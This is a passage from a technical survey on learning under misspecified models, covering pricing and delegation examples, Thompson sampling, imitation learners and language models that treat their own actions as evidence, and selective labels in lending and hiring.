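If the seller believes the shallow line, it charges the high price, where only the steep line predicts sales correctly, so the resulting sales are evidence for the steep line. If it believes the steep line, it charges the low price, where only the shallow line is correct, and the sales are evidence for the shallow line.

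Suppose that sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the seller is myopic and starts by giving each line a probability of 50%. It charges 10 only when it gives the shallow line a probability above 5/9, so it first charges 2. It sells about 34, which makes it 99.97% sure of the shallow line. It then charges 10 and sells about 2, which makes it practically certain of the steep line. It goes back to charging 2, and after four days it is again nearly certain of the shallow line, so the cycle repeats. Random variation in sales makes the cycle irregular, but in the long run the seller charges 2 on about 80% of days and earns an average of 58.4 a day.

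A learner that is 99.97% sure of something should be wrong only about once in 3,000 times. This seller reaches that level of confidence and then reverses itself about every five days. It never concludes that both lines are wrong, because Bayes' rule compares them only with each other.

The seller does better with the full range of lines. Esponda and Pouzo find a single equilibrium, in which the seller believes that demand is $40-\tfrac{10}{3}p$, considers the two prices equally good and charges 2 on 35 days out of 36. It still mispredicts sales at both prices. At the high price, for example, it expects to sell 6.7 units but sells 2. However, its revenue averages 66.7 a day, exactly as it expects, so it can't detect the error from its total revenue.

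*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that, after a long run, the learner's belief depends almost entirely on the share of time it has spent on each action. This share can converge even if the learner never stops switching between actions.

Their simplest example amounts to a rigged betting machine. A player bets on red or blue, and whichever color the player picks comes up only a quarter of the time. The player thinks the bet has no effect on the color. After betting mostly on red, the player has seen mostly blue and switches to blue, but then sees mostly red. In the long run, the player bets on each color half the time, believes that each comes up half the time, and expects to win half the bets but wins only a quarter.

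With three actions, even the share of past choices that went to each action can cycle forever. Each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, because a longer record takes longer to outweigh. Esponda and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the learner's belief almost surely converges when a single number identifies each hypothesis.

Patience reduced the chance of a lasting mistake when the model was correct, but it can make matters worse when the model is wrong. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies learners with two hypotheses, both wrong. In an example with three actions, a myopic learner's beliefs converge but a patient learner's do not.

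### The overconfident manager

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack modeled a learner who is wrong about just one thing, its own ability, and never questions it. Their 2018 model covers a manager who has to decide how much work to delegate to a team of unknown quality. For a numerical case, suppose that average output is

$$\text{ability} + \text{team quality} - \frac{(\text{delegation} - \text{team quality})^2}{100}$$

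so that the best amount of delegation equals the team's quality. Ability and team quality are both 50, but the manager is certain that its ability is 66.

Even if the manager starts with the right opinion of the team and delegates 50, it expects an output of 116 and gets 100. It can't attribute the shortfall to itself, so it concludes that the team is worse than it thought and delegates less. This lowers output, which seems to confirm that the team is poor. The table shows a manager that keeps each level of delegation long enough to learn the average output, and then judges the team by that output.

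| Delegation | Average output | Manager's new estimate of team quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 36.0 |
| 36.0 | 98.0 | 32.2 |
| 32.2 | 96.8 | 30.8 |
| 30 (in the limit) | 96 | 30 |

A manager that used its whole record would reach the same point more slowly. There it expects $66+30=96$ and gets 96, so it has no reason to revise its beliefs.

The manager underrates the team by 20 points, mostly because it overrates its own ability. If it had to keep delegating 50, it would underrate the team by 14 points and output would stay at 100. Acting on its belief adds the other 6 points of error and lowers output by 4 points.

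Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack found that the manager ends up further from the best action when mistakes carry a larger penalty. If the penalty for wrong delegation is 50% larger, the manager's estimate of the team falls to 23 and output falls to 89. The manager notices the lower output but blames the team for that too.

Underconfidence does less damage. A manager who is certain that its ability is 34 sees a higher output than it expected, 100, and at first rates the team at 70. It then delegates too much, so output falls and the manager lowers its estimate of the team to 64.

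The mistake lasts because the manager is certain of its own ability, not because the evidence is hard to get. A manager that was unsure of its ability could compare an output of 96 at a delegation of 30 with an output of 100 at a delegation of 50. Only an ability of 50 and a team quality of 50 fit both outputs.

### Thompson sampling under a wrong model

The seller who cycled and the manager who got stuck both took whichever action looked best. Thompson sampling adds randomness, which keeps a learner with a correct model from giving up on a good option too early. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze Thompson sampling under a wrong model with two options and two hypotheses.

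If the same option is best under both hypotheses, the learner always picks it, and Berk's theorem applies. If different options are best, the outcome depends on which hypothesis better fits the rewards from each option. In the examples below, the true average reward is 5 for option 1 and 4 for option 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Option 1 is always best under hypothesis A, and option 2 is always best under hypothesis B. The learner initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%.

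| A predicts (options 1, 2) | B predicts (options 1, 2) | Long-run belief | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 4.5 | 3, 6 | A | 0 |
| 8, 7 | 4.5, 4.6 | B | 1 |
| 5, 2 | 3, 4 | A or B, each with probability 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 7, 4 | 5, 6 | Never settles | 0.5 |

In the example where A predicts 8 and 7, A ranks the options correctly but overestimates both payoffs by 3. B's predictions are off by at most 0.6, but it ranks the options incorrectly. The learner settles on B because Bayes' rule favors accurate predictions, whether or not they lead to good decisions.

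When A predicts 5 and 2, each hypothesis is exactly right about the option it favors and wrong about the other. A learner that leans toward A mostly picks option 1 and so collects evidence for A, and the same happens with B and option 2. Early luck decides which hypothesis the learner settles on, and it then almost stops trying the other option. When A predicts 7 and 4, each hypothesis is wrong about the option it favors, as with the two demand lines, so the learner's belief keeps moving back and forth.

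Dai and colleagues show that Thompson sampling can therefore keep losing a fixed amount per round, whereas with a correct model its loss per round shrinks toward zero. Changing how the learner explores doesn't necessarily fix this. The truth and the hypotheses determine which pattern occurs, and the pattern is the same for any rule that bases its choices on the posterior and gives both options some chance of being chosen.

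Dai and colleagues also apply the result to a seller that has a fixed, wrong idea of how strongly customers respond to price and considers two possible levels of demand. The seller always settles on one price if it overestimates the response, but may switch prices forever if it underestimates it, like the seller in Esponda and Pouzo's example. Dai and colleagues expect a learner with many hypotheses to narrow them down to one or a few in most cases, because the conditions for keeping all of them become harder to meet as their number grows.

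### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Berk's theorem doesn't determine which hypothesis the learner will believe if several fit equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that when the hypotheses form a continuous range, the posterior favors those that still fit well when changed slightly. This applies to both correct and wrong models.

Jin's main example is a worker whose career is not advancing. The worker sees two measures of performance that both average zero, and explains them by ability $q$ and circumstances $c$, each between 0 and 1. The model predicts averages of $q(c-d)$ and $q(q-c)$, where $d$ is a known constant, set here to 0.5. One explanation is that the worker has no ability, which makes both averages zero whatever the circumstances. The other is that ability and circumstances both equal 0.5, which makes both differences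 zero.

Both explanations fit the data equally well, but the first only needs $q$ to be near 0, while the second needs both $q$ and $c$ to be near 0.5. On a graph of $q$ against $c$, the combinations that nearly fit form a thin strip along the whole edge where $q=0$ and a small patch around (0.5, 0.5). More data makes the strip narrower but shrinks the patch in both directions. After $t$ observations, the strip's area is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ and the patch's to $1/t$, so the odds for "no ability" grow like $\sqrt t$.

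This is slow compared with the exponential growth in Liang's example. If the worker starts with a uniform prior and we ignore chance variation in the data, the odds for "no ability" are about 10 to 1 after 10,000 observations and 95 to 1 after a million. In a real career, the prior would matter much more.

The choice between explanations still matters for learners with a lot of data, because it affects what they do next. Better circumstances would raise the worker's output if ability is 0.5 but not if it is zero, so a worker who believes it is zero has no reason to change jobs and find out.

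Jin proves that any action a learner settles on must be the best one under a belief in the explanations that the posterior favors in this way. Sometimes no action meets this condition, and the learner cycles among actions. This can happen even when the model is correct, but only if the true value lies in a set that has zero probability under the prior.

### Informative experiments under a wrong model

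Choosing experiments for their information rather than their immediate payoff may not avoid these problems. The learner has to use its model to judge which experiments are informative, and if the model is wrong, this can mislead it more than choosing at random would.

Suppose a farmer wants to know how a crop's yield depends on the amount of fertilizer, from 0 to 10 bags, and assumes the relationship is a straight line. The best way to estimate the slope is then to use 0 bags on half of the plots and 10 on the other half, which gives three times the precision of spreading the amounts evenly. But suppose the true yield is $100-(x-5)^2$ for $x$ bags, which is 75 at both ends and 100 in the middle. The farmer concludes that the yield is 75 whatever the amount, and the typical error (root mean square) over the whole range is 18. With amounts spread evenly, the farmer would also fit a flat line,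 but at 91.7, with a typical error of 7.5.

The even spread would also reveal the problem, because plots in the middle would do better than the line predicts and plots at the ends would do worse. But the results at 0 and 10 bags fit a straight line perfectly, so more of the same data would only make the farmer more confident in that line.

The error can be worse when each experiment depends on earlier results. Suppose a program gives every email a score from 0 to 100, with scores spread evenly, and a learner assumes that all messages above some cutoff are spam. The learner searches for the cutoff by repeated halving, asking a person to label the messages it picks. It first asks about a message with a score of 50, is told that the message is not spam, and never asks about a lower score. After ten labels, it places the cutoff at 60, to within about 0.1 points.

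In fact, messages are spam if they score above 60 or between 5 and 45. The learner's cutoff misclassifies 40% of all messages. A cutoff of 5 would misclassify only 15%, and a learner with a large random sample would have found it.

Reweighting the results, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does, can correct this if the learner sometimes chooses at random. If the learner also asked for labels on 1,000 random messages, about 400 of those labels would contradict the cutoff of 60. The ten targeted labels would carry little weight, and the learner would move to a cutoff near 5. Reweighting can't help if some cases can never be selected, such as the farmer's plots with 5 bags.

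If the model turns out to be right, random trials are inefficient, because the learner would need about 1,000 random labels to locate the cutoff as precisely as it would with the ten targeted ones. Even with reweighting, the learner can find only the best hypothesis in its model, and no single cutoff can classify all these messages correctly.

Some wrong models make random trials useless to the learner itself. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a learner with a wrong model can hold false beliefs that depend on its own actions even if it never stops experimenting. If the player at the rigged machine chose every bet by tossing a coin, the player would still believe that each color comes up half the time, whatever the bet. Someone who counted the colors separately for each bet would probably spot the rigging within a few dozen spins, but under the wrong model the player has no reason to do so.

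## What happens when a learner treats its own actions as evidence?

A learner that treats its own actions as evidence can become confident in something it only guessed. An informed expert's action has probability $p(a_t \mid \text{record}, \theta)$, which depends on $\theta$, so the action is evidence about $\theta$, like the insider's choice in the three-trial example. The learner's own action depends only on its record, so its probability cancels in the posterior. A learner that gets its model by watching experts and then starts acting for itself can easily confuse the two, though few people would when writing out a posterior by hand.

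### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and opens a box. The learner watches many such games without the expert's information. The paper's expert is always right, but the argument also works for one who is right 90% of the time.

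As long as the learner only watches, it should learn from the expert's choice. If the expert picks box 1, the probability that the prize is there becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

Now the learner has to play, and it tries to do what the expert would do. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then updates as if the expert had made this choice, its belief that the prize is in box 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 before it has seen anything. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the learner can buy the contents of its box for 80. It expects to gain 10 by buying, but on average it loses 30.

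The mistake can also compound. If the learner has to choose again before looking, it expects the expert to pick box 1 with probability 0.82. If the learner picks box 1 again, its belief rises to 0.988. After enough such choices, it will be practically certain of one box, and that box is equally likely to be either of the two.

Looking inside the box settles the matter, but noisy results may not. Ortega and colleagues' other example is a bandit problem with five options. The best option pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A learner starts with a belief of 0.20 in each option, and tries one of them once. Its belief that this option is the best then becomes:

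| | If the option pays | If it does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Learner counts only the result | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Learner also counts its own choice | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The mistaken learner's belief in the option goes up even when the option fails, because the learner treats its own choice as if an expert had made it. An expert's choice would favor that option over any other by 6 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only 3 to 1.

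More trials don't correct this error. A learner that is nearly convinced that a wrong option is best picks it in about 60% of rounds, and each time, treating the choice as evidence shifts its beliefs more than the typical result does. Even allowing for the rounds in which it tries the best option, the odds it assigns to the wrong option over the best one grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round. With correct updating, those odds would shrink by about a third per round.

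Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of learner. One of the mistaken learners picked the same wrong option 19 times, although it got only 5 rewards in the whole run. Another mostly settled on a different wrong option, and the third found the best one. All three correct learners found the best option and picked it 8 or 9 times in the last 10 rounds.

### Observing and intervening

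A learner can avoid this error by treating its own action as an intervention, which gives it no reason to revise its beliefs about what came before. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a farmer's sprinkler, whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about how much rain to expect. Someone who turns it on for ten minutes doesn't learn this from their own action, although the pavement gets wet in both cases.

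Causal theory writes an intervention as $\text{do}(a)$. In the box and bandit examples, the two ways of updating on an action $a$ and a result $o$ are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second formula updates on the action's result but not on the action itself. The Bayesian bandit learners in earlier sections update this way because their models never assign expert probabilities to their own actions.

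To use the formula, a learner has to know what causes what. If the box was chosen first and someone then put the prize in it, opening box 1 would be a reason to expect the prize there. The probabilities of the choices and contents could be the same in both stories, so a table of past games would not show which one is true.

When a learner treats its actions as interventions, imitating an expert amounts to Thompson sampling. The learner draws a hypothesis and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. It explores because it is unsure which expert to imitate. Ortega and colleagues note that its behavior converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

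### Learners trained on experts' records

A learner can mistake its own actions for evidence without explicitly using Bayes' rule. Many machine-learning systems learn by predicting the next item in a long sequence. If the sequences come from experts with hidden information, a system predicts them best by treating each past action as a clue to that information. It does the same when the past actions are its own.

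Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The drivers hear the weather forecast and slow down when it warns of ice, but the car has no forecast. It may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road.

The same thing can happen when a language model writes text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was. The model may therefore treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the name with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues add that training a later model on such text will confirm the error.

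More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the model already predicts them correctly. Vuorio and colleagues checked this by training neural networks on the five-option bandit, with new expert data for every update. The networks closely matched the mistaken policy calculated from the formula and did much worse than the expert.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different way of training. In what they call counterfactual teaching, the learner chooses an action, and the expert, who knows $\theta$, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The training penalizes the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the game continues from the learner's action. For results, the learner trains on what actually happens, which is called factual teaching. Because the past actions come from the learner, they carry no hidden information about $\theta$, and the best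 predictor does not use them as evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues prove that training to the optimum in this way gives the same probabilities as the intervention formula.

This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations alone don't show what the expert would have done after an action the expert didn't take. Another recording might contain that action, but it might come from a game with a different $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open.

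Vuorio and colleagues solve part of the problem. They prove that demonstrations are enough if each one is infinitely long and covers every action in every situation, because each demonstration then shows how the world responds under one value of $\theta$. Real demonstrations don't meet these conditions, so their practical method also lets the learner explore. The method trains one network to infer the hidden information from results alone, then uses its inferences to learn what the expert does in each case.

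Vuorio and colleagues tested their method on three simulated control tasks: a lunar lander with unknown controls, a running robot with an unknown target speed, and a four-legged robot with an unknown destination. Plain imitation did much worse than an imitator that had the hidden information. A method in which the learner asks the expert for advice during training did nearly as well as that imitator on all three tasks. Vuorio and colleagues' method matched the expert-advice method on two tasks and came close on the third.

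Douglas and colleagues test another remedy, which needs no expert: they retrain a model on records of its own actions and their real outcomes. In their test, a padlock has 15 switches, ten with the same correct setting in every game and five whose correct settings change between games. The experts know the whole code, so they never need to flip a switch back. A model trained on their games learns to predict that any of the last five switches is right once someone has flipped it, even when the model itself did the flipping. Retraining cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the correct settings for the last five switches.

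### Evidence about one's own future choices

A predictor can also treat its own action as evidence about what it will do next. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose afterward, and all other sequences lose. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then has to produce the moves of a winning game.

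Only a quarter of the random players who start with a diamond win, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always complete the set, because only the moves that complete the set win from there. It usually avoids the better opening because most random players who chose it made mistakes later.

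Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. Its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, with the odds doubling each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite game with a win-or-lose reward, as long as the initial policy gives every action some probability.

### When the error disappears

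If the expert has no information that the learner lacks, the learner can learn nothing new from the expert's actions, and both formulas give the same answer. The error is also small when the results are informative enough to reveal $\theta$ quickly. Suppose the best option in the bandit paid 95% of the time and the others only 5%. Each try of a wrong option would then typically cut the odds of that option relative to the best one by more than half, even if the learner still counted its own choice as evidence.

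Vuorio and colleagues expect the error to be largest when the expert is consistent and the results are noisy, because most of the apparent evidence then comes from the actions. It can also be large when the hidden information always affects what the expert does but only sometimes affects the results. The icy road is an example, since a car can travel fast for a long time before it reaches any ice.

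### Agents that predict their own actions

Some theorists think a learner should assign probabilities to its own actions and update on them, because the learner is part of the world it is trying to predict. The discussion so far has made this look like a mistake.

AIXI, the ideal Bayesian agent from the section on exploration, uses hypotheses that take its actions as given and predict only percepts (observations and rewards), so its actions don't count as evidence about those hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict actions and percepts as one sequence. A hypothesis can then gain weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it predicts percepts no better than other hypotheses do.

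Treating its own actions as evidence can prevent joint AIXI from learning a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the agent's last action. For some infinite sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. Standard AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes.

The failure depends partly on the fact that joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 at every step, it learns every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They doubt that anything similar holds for environments with randomness, but the question is open.

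The proof of this failure uses an adversarially chosen sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so the result does not show that it would behave badly in practice.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for joint models, in which each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that includes the learner. This is useful when other agents resemble the learner, for example because they are copies of the same AI model. The learner's own actions are then real evidence about what those agents will do.

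The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A learner that treats its action as an intervention holds its belief about the other player fixed, and always expects to gain 1 by defecting. A learner that treats its action as evidence may instead expect the other player to match its choice with probability $p$. It then expects $2p$ from cooperating and $3-2p$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 3/4. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory supports it, while causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

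Joint models can also improve predictions. Suppose the learner and another player each follow one of 100 equally likely policies. If the learner treats the two policies as unrelated, it gives the true pair a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. If it knows that both players follow the same policy, the probability is 1 in 100. A standard bound on a Bayesian's total prediction error is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so the bound halves from 9.2 to 4.6.

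This is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller in both cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proves that a joint prior predicts at least as well, on average, as a version that treats agent and environment as unrelated. However, that average uses the joint prior's own probabilities, so the result doesn't guarantee this for a learner that assumes similarities where there are none. When a prior treats the agent and its environment as independent from the start, the joint agent behaves just like an ordinary one.

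The two positions are closer than they look. Both papers trace joint AIXI's trouble to its misspecified model of its own behavior, which arises because the agent is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe. If a joint model gives some probability to the true universe, including the agent, its predictions converge to the truth along the path the agent takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs hypothesis classes that satisfy this condition, and Wyeth and Hutter themselves praise an earlier construction of the same kind. Both constructions model ideal agents with unlimited computing power, so they don't show that a practical system would meet the condition.

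In the original box example, the learner went wrong because it was certain that its choices were an expert's. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 50% chance that its choices are as well informed as the expert's, and a 50% chance that they are random. If it plays ten games with new boxes and finds five prizes and five frogs, the chance that it is well informed falls to 0.6%. It can then go on modeling its own actions without harm, because it has learned that its actions carry no information about the boxes.

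Whether a learner's action is evidence about something it wants to predict depends on whether the two share a cause. Its choice is evidence about what a copy of it will choose, because the same program produces both choices, but its guess about where a prize is isn't evidence about the prize's location, because the two have no common cause.

### Do language models recognize their own text?

A language model can't treat its own text differently from text from other sources unless it can distinguish the two. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models can make this distinction after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

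Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions. Each model then read all the answers, including its own, while researchers measured the entropy of its predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word), which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, even though all the answers were presented as the assistant's reply. Because this held for all five, one model writing unusually predictable text can't be the whole explanation.

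Across model families and sizes, they report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text. Part of that difference comes from the chat format. In comparisons that kept the format the same, the advantage was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of entropy, and a choice between two equally likely tokens has 0.69.)

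One model, OLMo-3 32B, was also tested at different stages of its training. The original text predictor showed essentially no effect. After training on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only in the assistant's part of the conversation. After training on preferences between answers, the effect appeared elsewhere too. Both stages can use text the model didn't write, so recognizing its own text doesn't require the kind of training on its own actions that Douglas and colleagues recommend.

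Another experiment supplied the first words of a model's answer. When asked to think of a food, Llama-3.1-70B usually seems to settle on one before it starts to answer. The researchers made its answer begin with "Haggis is" and compared this with the same opening after a request to describe haggis. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when the model hadn't been asked about haggis, and this held for all eight topics they tried.

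The model could often report such interference when asked. On five topics where it did so reliably, it put the probability that someone else had written the opening at 56% to 99%. Replacing its stored representation of the open-ended question with that of the matching specific question lowered this probability to below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. This suggests that the model checks its answer against what it had intended to say. These reports relied on a different internal mechanism from the one that affects entropy.

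These results show that post-trained models have some of the information they would need to avoid mistaking their guesses for evidence, but not that they use it for that purpose. Entropy measures how sure a model is of its next words, not how sure it is that they are true. A model that has guessed "Maxwell" might be confident that it will keep writing about Maxwell without being any more confident that Maxwell wrote the paper. But its entropy would probably also be low if it had taken its guess as evidence that he did.

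A more direct test would compare a model's probability for "Maxwell" before and after it makes the guess, and again after a well-informed user gives the same name. If the model doesn't treat its own guess as evidence, only the user's statement should raise the probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this. They also used simple questions and models well behind the best available. They did not study agents that alternate between their own actions and outside material such as files and search results, where confusing the two would do the most harm.

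## What do lenders, employers and police learn from the cases they select?

Lenders, employers and police learn mostly about the people they accept and the places they search. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a firm sees how candidates perform only if it hires them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome a model tries to predict. A wrong rejection can last indefinitely, because it prevents the bank or firm from getting the evidence that would correct it.

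### A lender that gives up on good borrowers

Suppose a lender gets applications from a group it has never lent to. It starts by treating every repayment rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, and lends as long as its estimate is at least 50%. With this prior, the estimate falls below 50% as soon as defaults outnumber repayments, and the lender then stops lending to the group for good.

If the true repayment rate is 80%, let $h$ be the chance that defaults ever get one ahead. The first borrower defaults with probability 0.2, and the lender stops at once. Otherwise repayments lead by one, so defaults have to gain one to draw level and one more to get ahead. The chance of that is $h \times h$, which gives

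$$h = 0.2 + 0.8h^2$$

The solutions are 1/4 and 1. Repayments outnumber defaults on average, so stopping is not certain, and the answer is 1/4. One lender in four eventually refuses a group in which 80% would repay. Most of them stop very early. Of all lenders, 20% stop after one loan, another 3.2% after three and 1% after five.

These lenders have updated correctly. One that stopped after a single default estimates a repayment rate of 1/3 and still gives a 25% chance that the true rate is above 50%. The three in four lenders that keep lending will see their estimates approach 80%. Two banks with the same prior and the same kind of customers can therefore end up with opposite policies, each supported by its own record.

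The opposite mistake, making loans that should be refused, doesn't last. If the true rate is 20%, the lender is certain to stop lending, after 1.7 loans on average. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry in neural networks that approve loans.

Like other learners that discount the future, a lender may be right to stop for good, but it should be more lenient at first. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, shows that its best policy is a cutoff that gets stricter as outcomes accumulate. Suppose a repaid loan gains as much as a default loses, and each applicant counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. The lender in the example should then continue after one default but stop after two in a row, which cuts its chance of wrongly giving up from 25% to about 6%. Wei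 also finds that a lender that cares only about its long-run average payoff should always give applicants some chance of acceptance.

### When the loan file leaves something out

The lender's posterior was correct because its decisions depended only on its record, but real loan decisions often depend on other information too. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of staff who reject an applicant with a court judgment even though the bank's scoring model, which doesn't include such judgments, recommends approval.

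Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. Half of them have steady jobs and repay 90% of the time, while the other half repay 50% of the time, so the overall rate is 70%. A loan officer finds out in conversation who has a steady job but doesn't write it down. The officer approves 80% of the applicants with steady jobs and 20% of the others. That makes 500 loans, of which 360 + 50 = 410 are repaid.

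A Bayesian who sees only the files and the outcomes, and ignores how the officer chose, gets a posterior centered on 82% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The true rate is seven standard deviations away, and more loans approved in the same way would make the Bayesian surer of 82%. If the bank then approved all such applicants automatically, it would expect 18% to default, but 30% would.

Horvitz–Thompson weighting doesn't help here. The analyst has to work out each borrower's chance of approval from the file, and because all the files are the same, every borrower gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 82%.

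Other corrections replace the missing information with an assumption. James Heckman's 1979 method models the approval and the outcome together, so that something outside the file can affect both. Kozodoi and colleagues note that the version for yes-or-no outcomes assumes normally distributed errors. Many lenders use "reject inference", which fills in guessed outcomes for the applicants they turned down. A model trained on approved borrowers would predict that 82% of these applicants would repay too, although only 58% would. One variant lets the lender assume that rejected applicants are riskier, but the lender has to decide how much riskier.

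Chen, Li and Mao (2025) use disagreement between officers in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. Suppose applications are assigned to officers at random, and a second officer approves 90% of applicants with steady jobs and 30% of the others. This officer approves 600 of 1,000 applications, and 480 of the borrowers repay. That is 100 more approvals and 70 more repayments than the first officer had, which gives the correct repayment rate of 70%.

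This works because the second officer is more lenient than the first by the same amount toward both kinds of applicant. If the second officer instead approved everyone with a steady job and 20% of the others, the 100 extra approvals would bring 90 extra repayments, and the estimate would be 90%. Chen and colleagues consider the condition for an exact answer too strong, and also derive ranges that hold without it. In the original example, the second officer's record alone puts the rate between 48%, if all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 88%, if all would have repaid.

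An analyst can estimate a range for the repayment rate from one officer's record by assuming a limit on how much approved and rejected applicants differ. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, sets a maximum ratio between the two groups' odds of a given outcome, for people with the same file. With a maximum of 4, the first officer's record gives a repayment rate between 68% and 88%, which includes the true rate. With a maximum of 2, the range narrows to 76% to 86% and misses the true rate. The true ratio is 3.3, but the analyst couldn't learn that from the officer's record.

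### Evidence from lending

Most lenders have far more missing outcomes than this example does. The 2012 records that Mansouri uses from LendingClub, an online lending platform, contain 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications, so about 86% of the outcomes are unknown.

To test a correction properly, researchers need to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from a lender that had approved some small loans at random, which gave them a representative sample of all applicants. They found that reject inference improved the scoring model only modestly. Removing bias from the training data can add so much noise that the predictions get no better.

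Correcting the model's evaluation was more useful. Testing a scoring model only on approved borrowers makes it look better than it is, because it has already screened out the applicants it scored as riskiest. Kozodoi and colleagues instead evaluated models on approved and rejected applicants together, using prior knowledge about how many rejected applicants would default. They estimate that using this evaluation to choose the approval rate would raise profit by about 8%.

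Random approvals are expensive, so it matters which missing outcomes a lender tries to recover. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan repayment outcomes, then recovering about 16% of them to estimate how large a model's worst errors were. Choosing the cases whose outcomes could change the estimate most removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with only 16% when cases were chosen at random.

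### Who gets an interview?

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compared human recruiters with two algorithms, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Both algorithms learned from past interviews which applicants the firm was likely to hire. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, while the other, an upper confidence bound (UCB) policy, added a bonus for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in its data.

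| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired, if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The firm never interviewed many of the people the algorithms would have picked, so the 32% and 27% are estimates. Li and colleagues reweighted the results of similar applicants whom the firm did interview. This method would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't show. To check, Li and colleagues relied on the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden weaknesses, applicants who got past a strict one should have done better in interviews. They didn't, so the algorithms' advantage over human recruiters is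 probably real.

There is less evidence that the exploring algorithm did well because it learned more. Neither algorithm showed visible signs of learning during the 16-month comparison. Learning was slow because they could add a candidate's result to their data only if the firm had actually interviewed that person. Li and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which the hiring prospects of Black applicants steadily improved. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the other one, which rarely selected Black applicants and so got little data on them.

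The study also measures a candidate's quality by whether the firm hired them, so an algorithm that scores well may have learned the interviewers' prejudices along with their good judgment. Too few people had job performance ratings to check whether it had.

### Where do the police look for crime?

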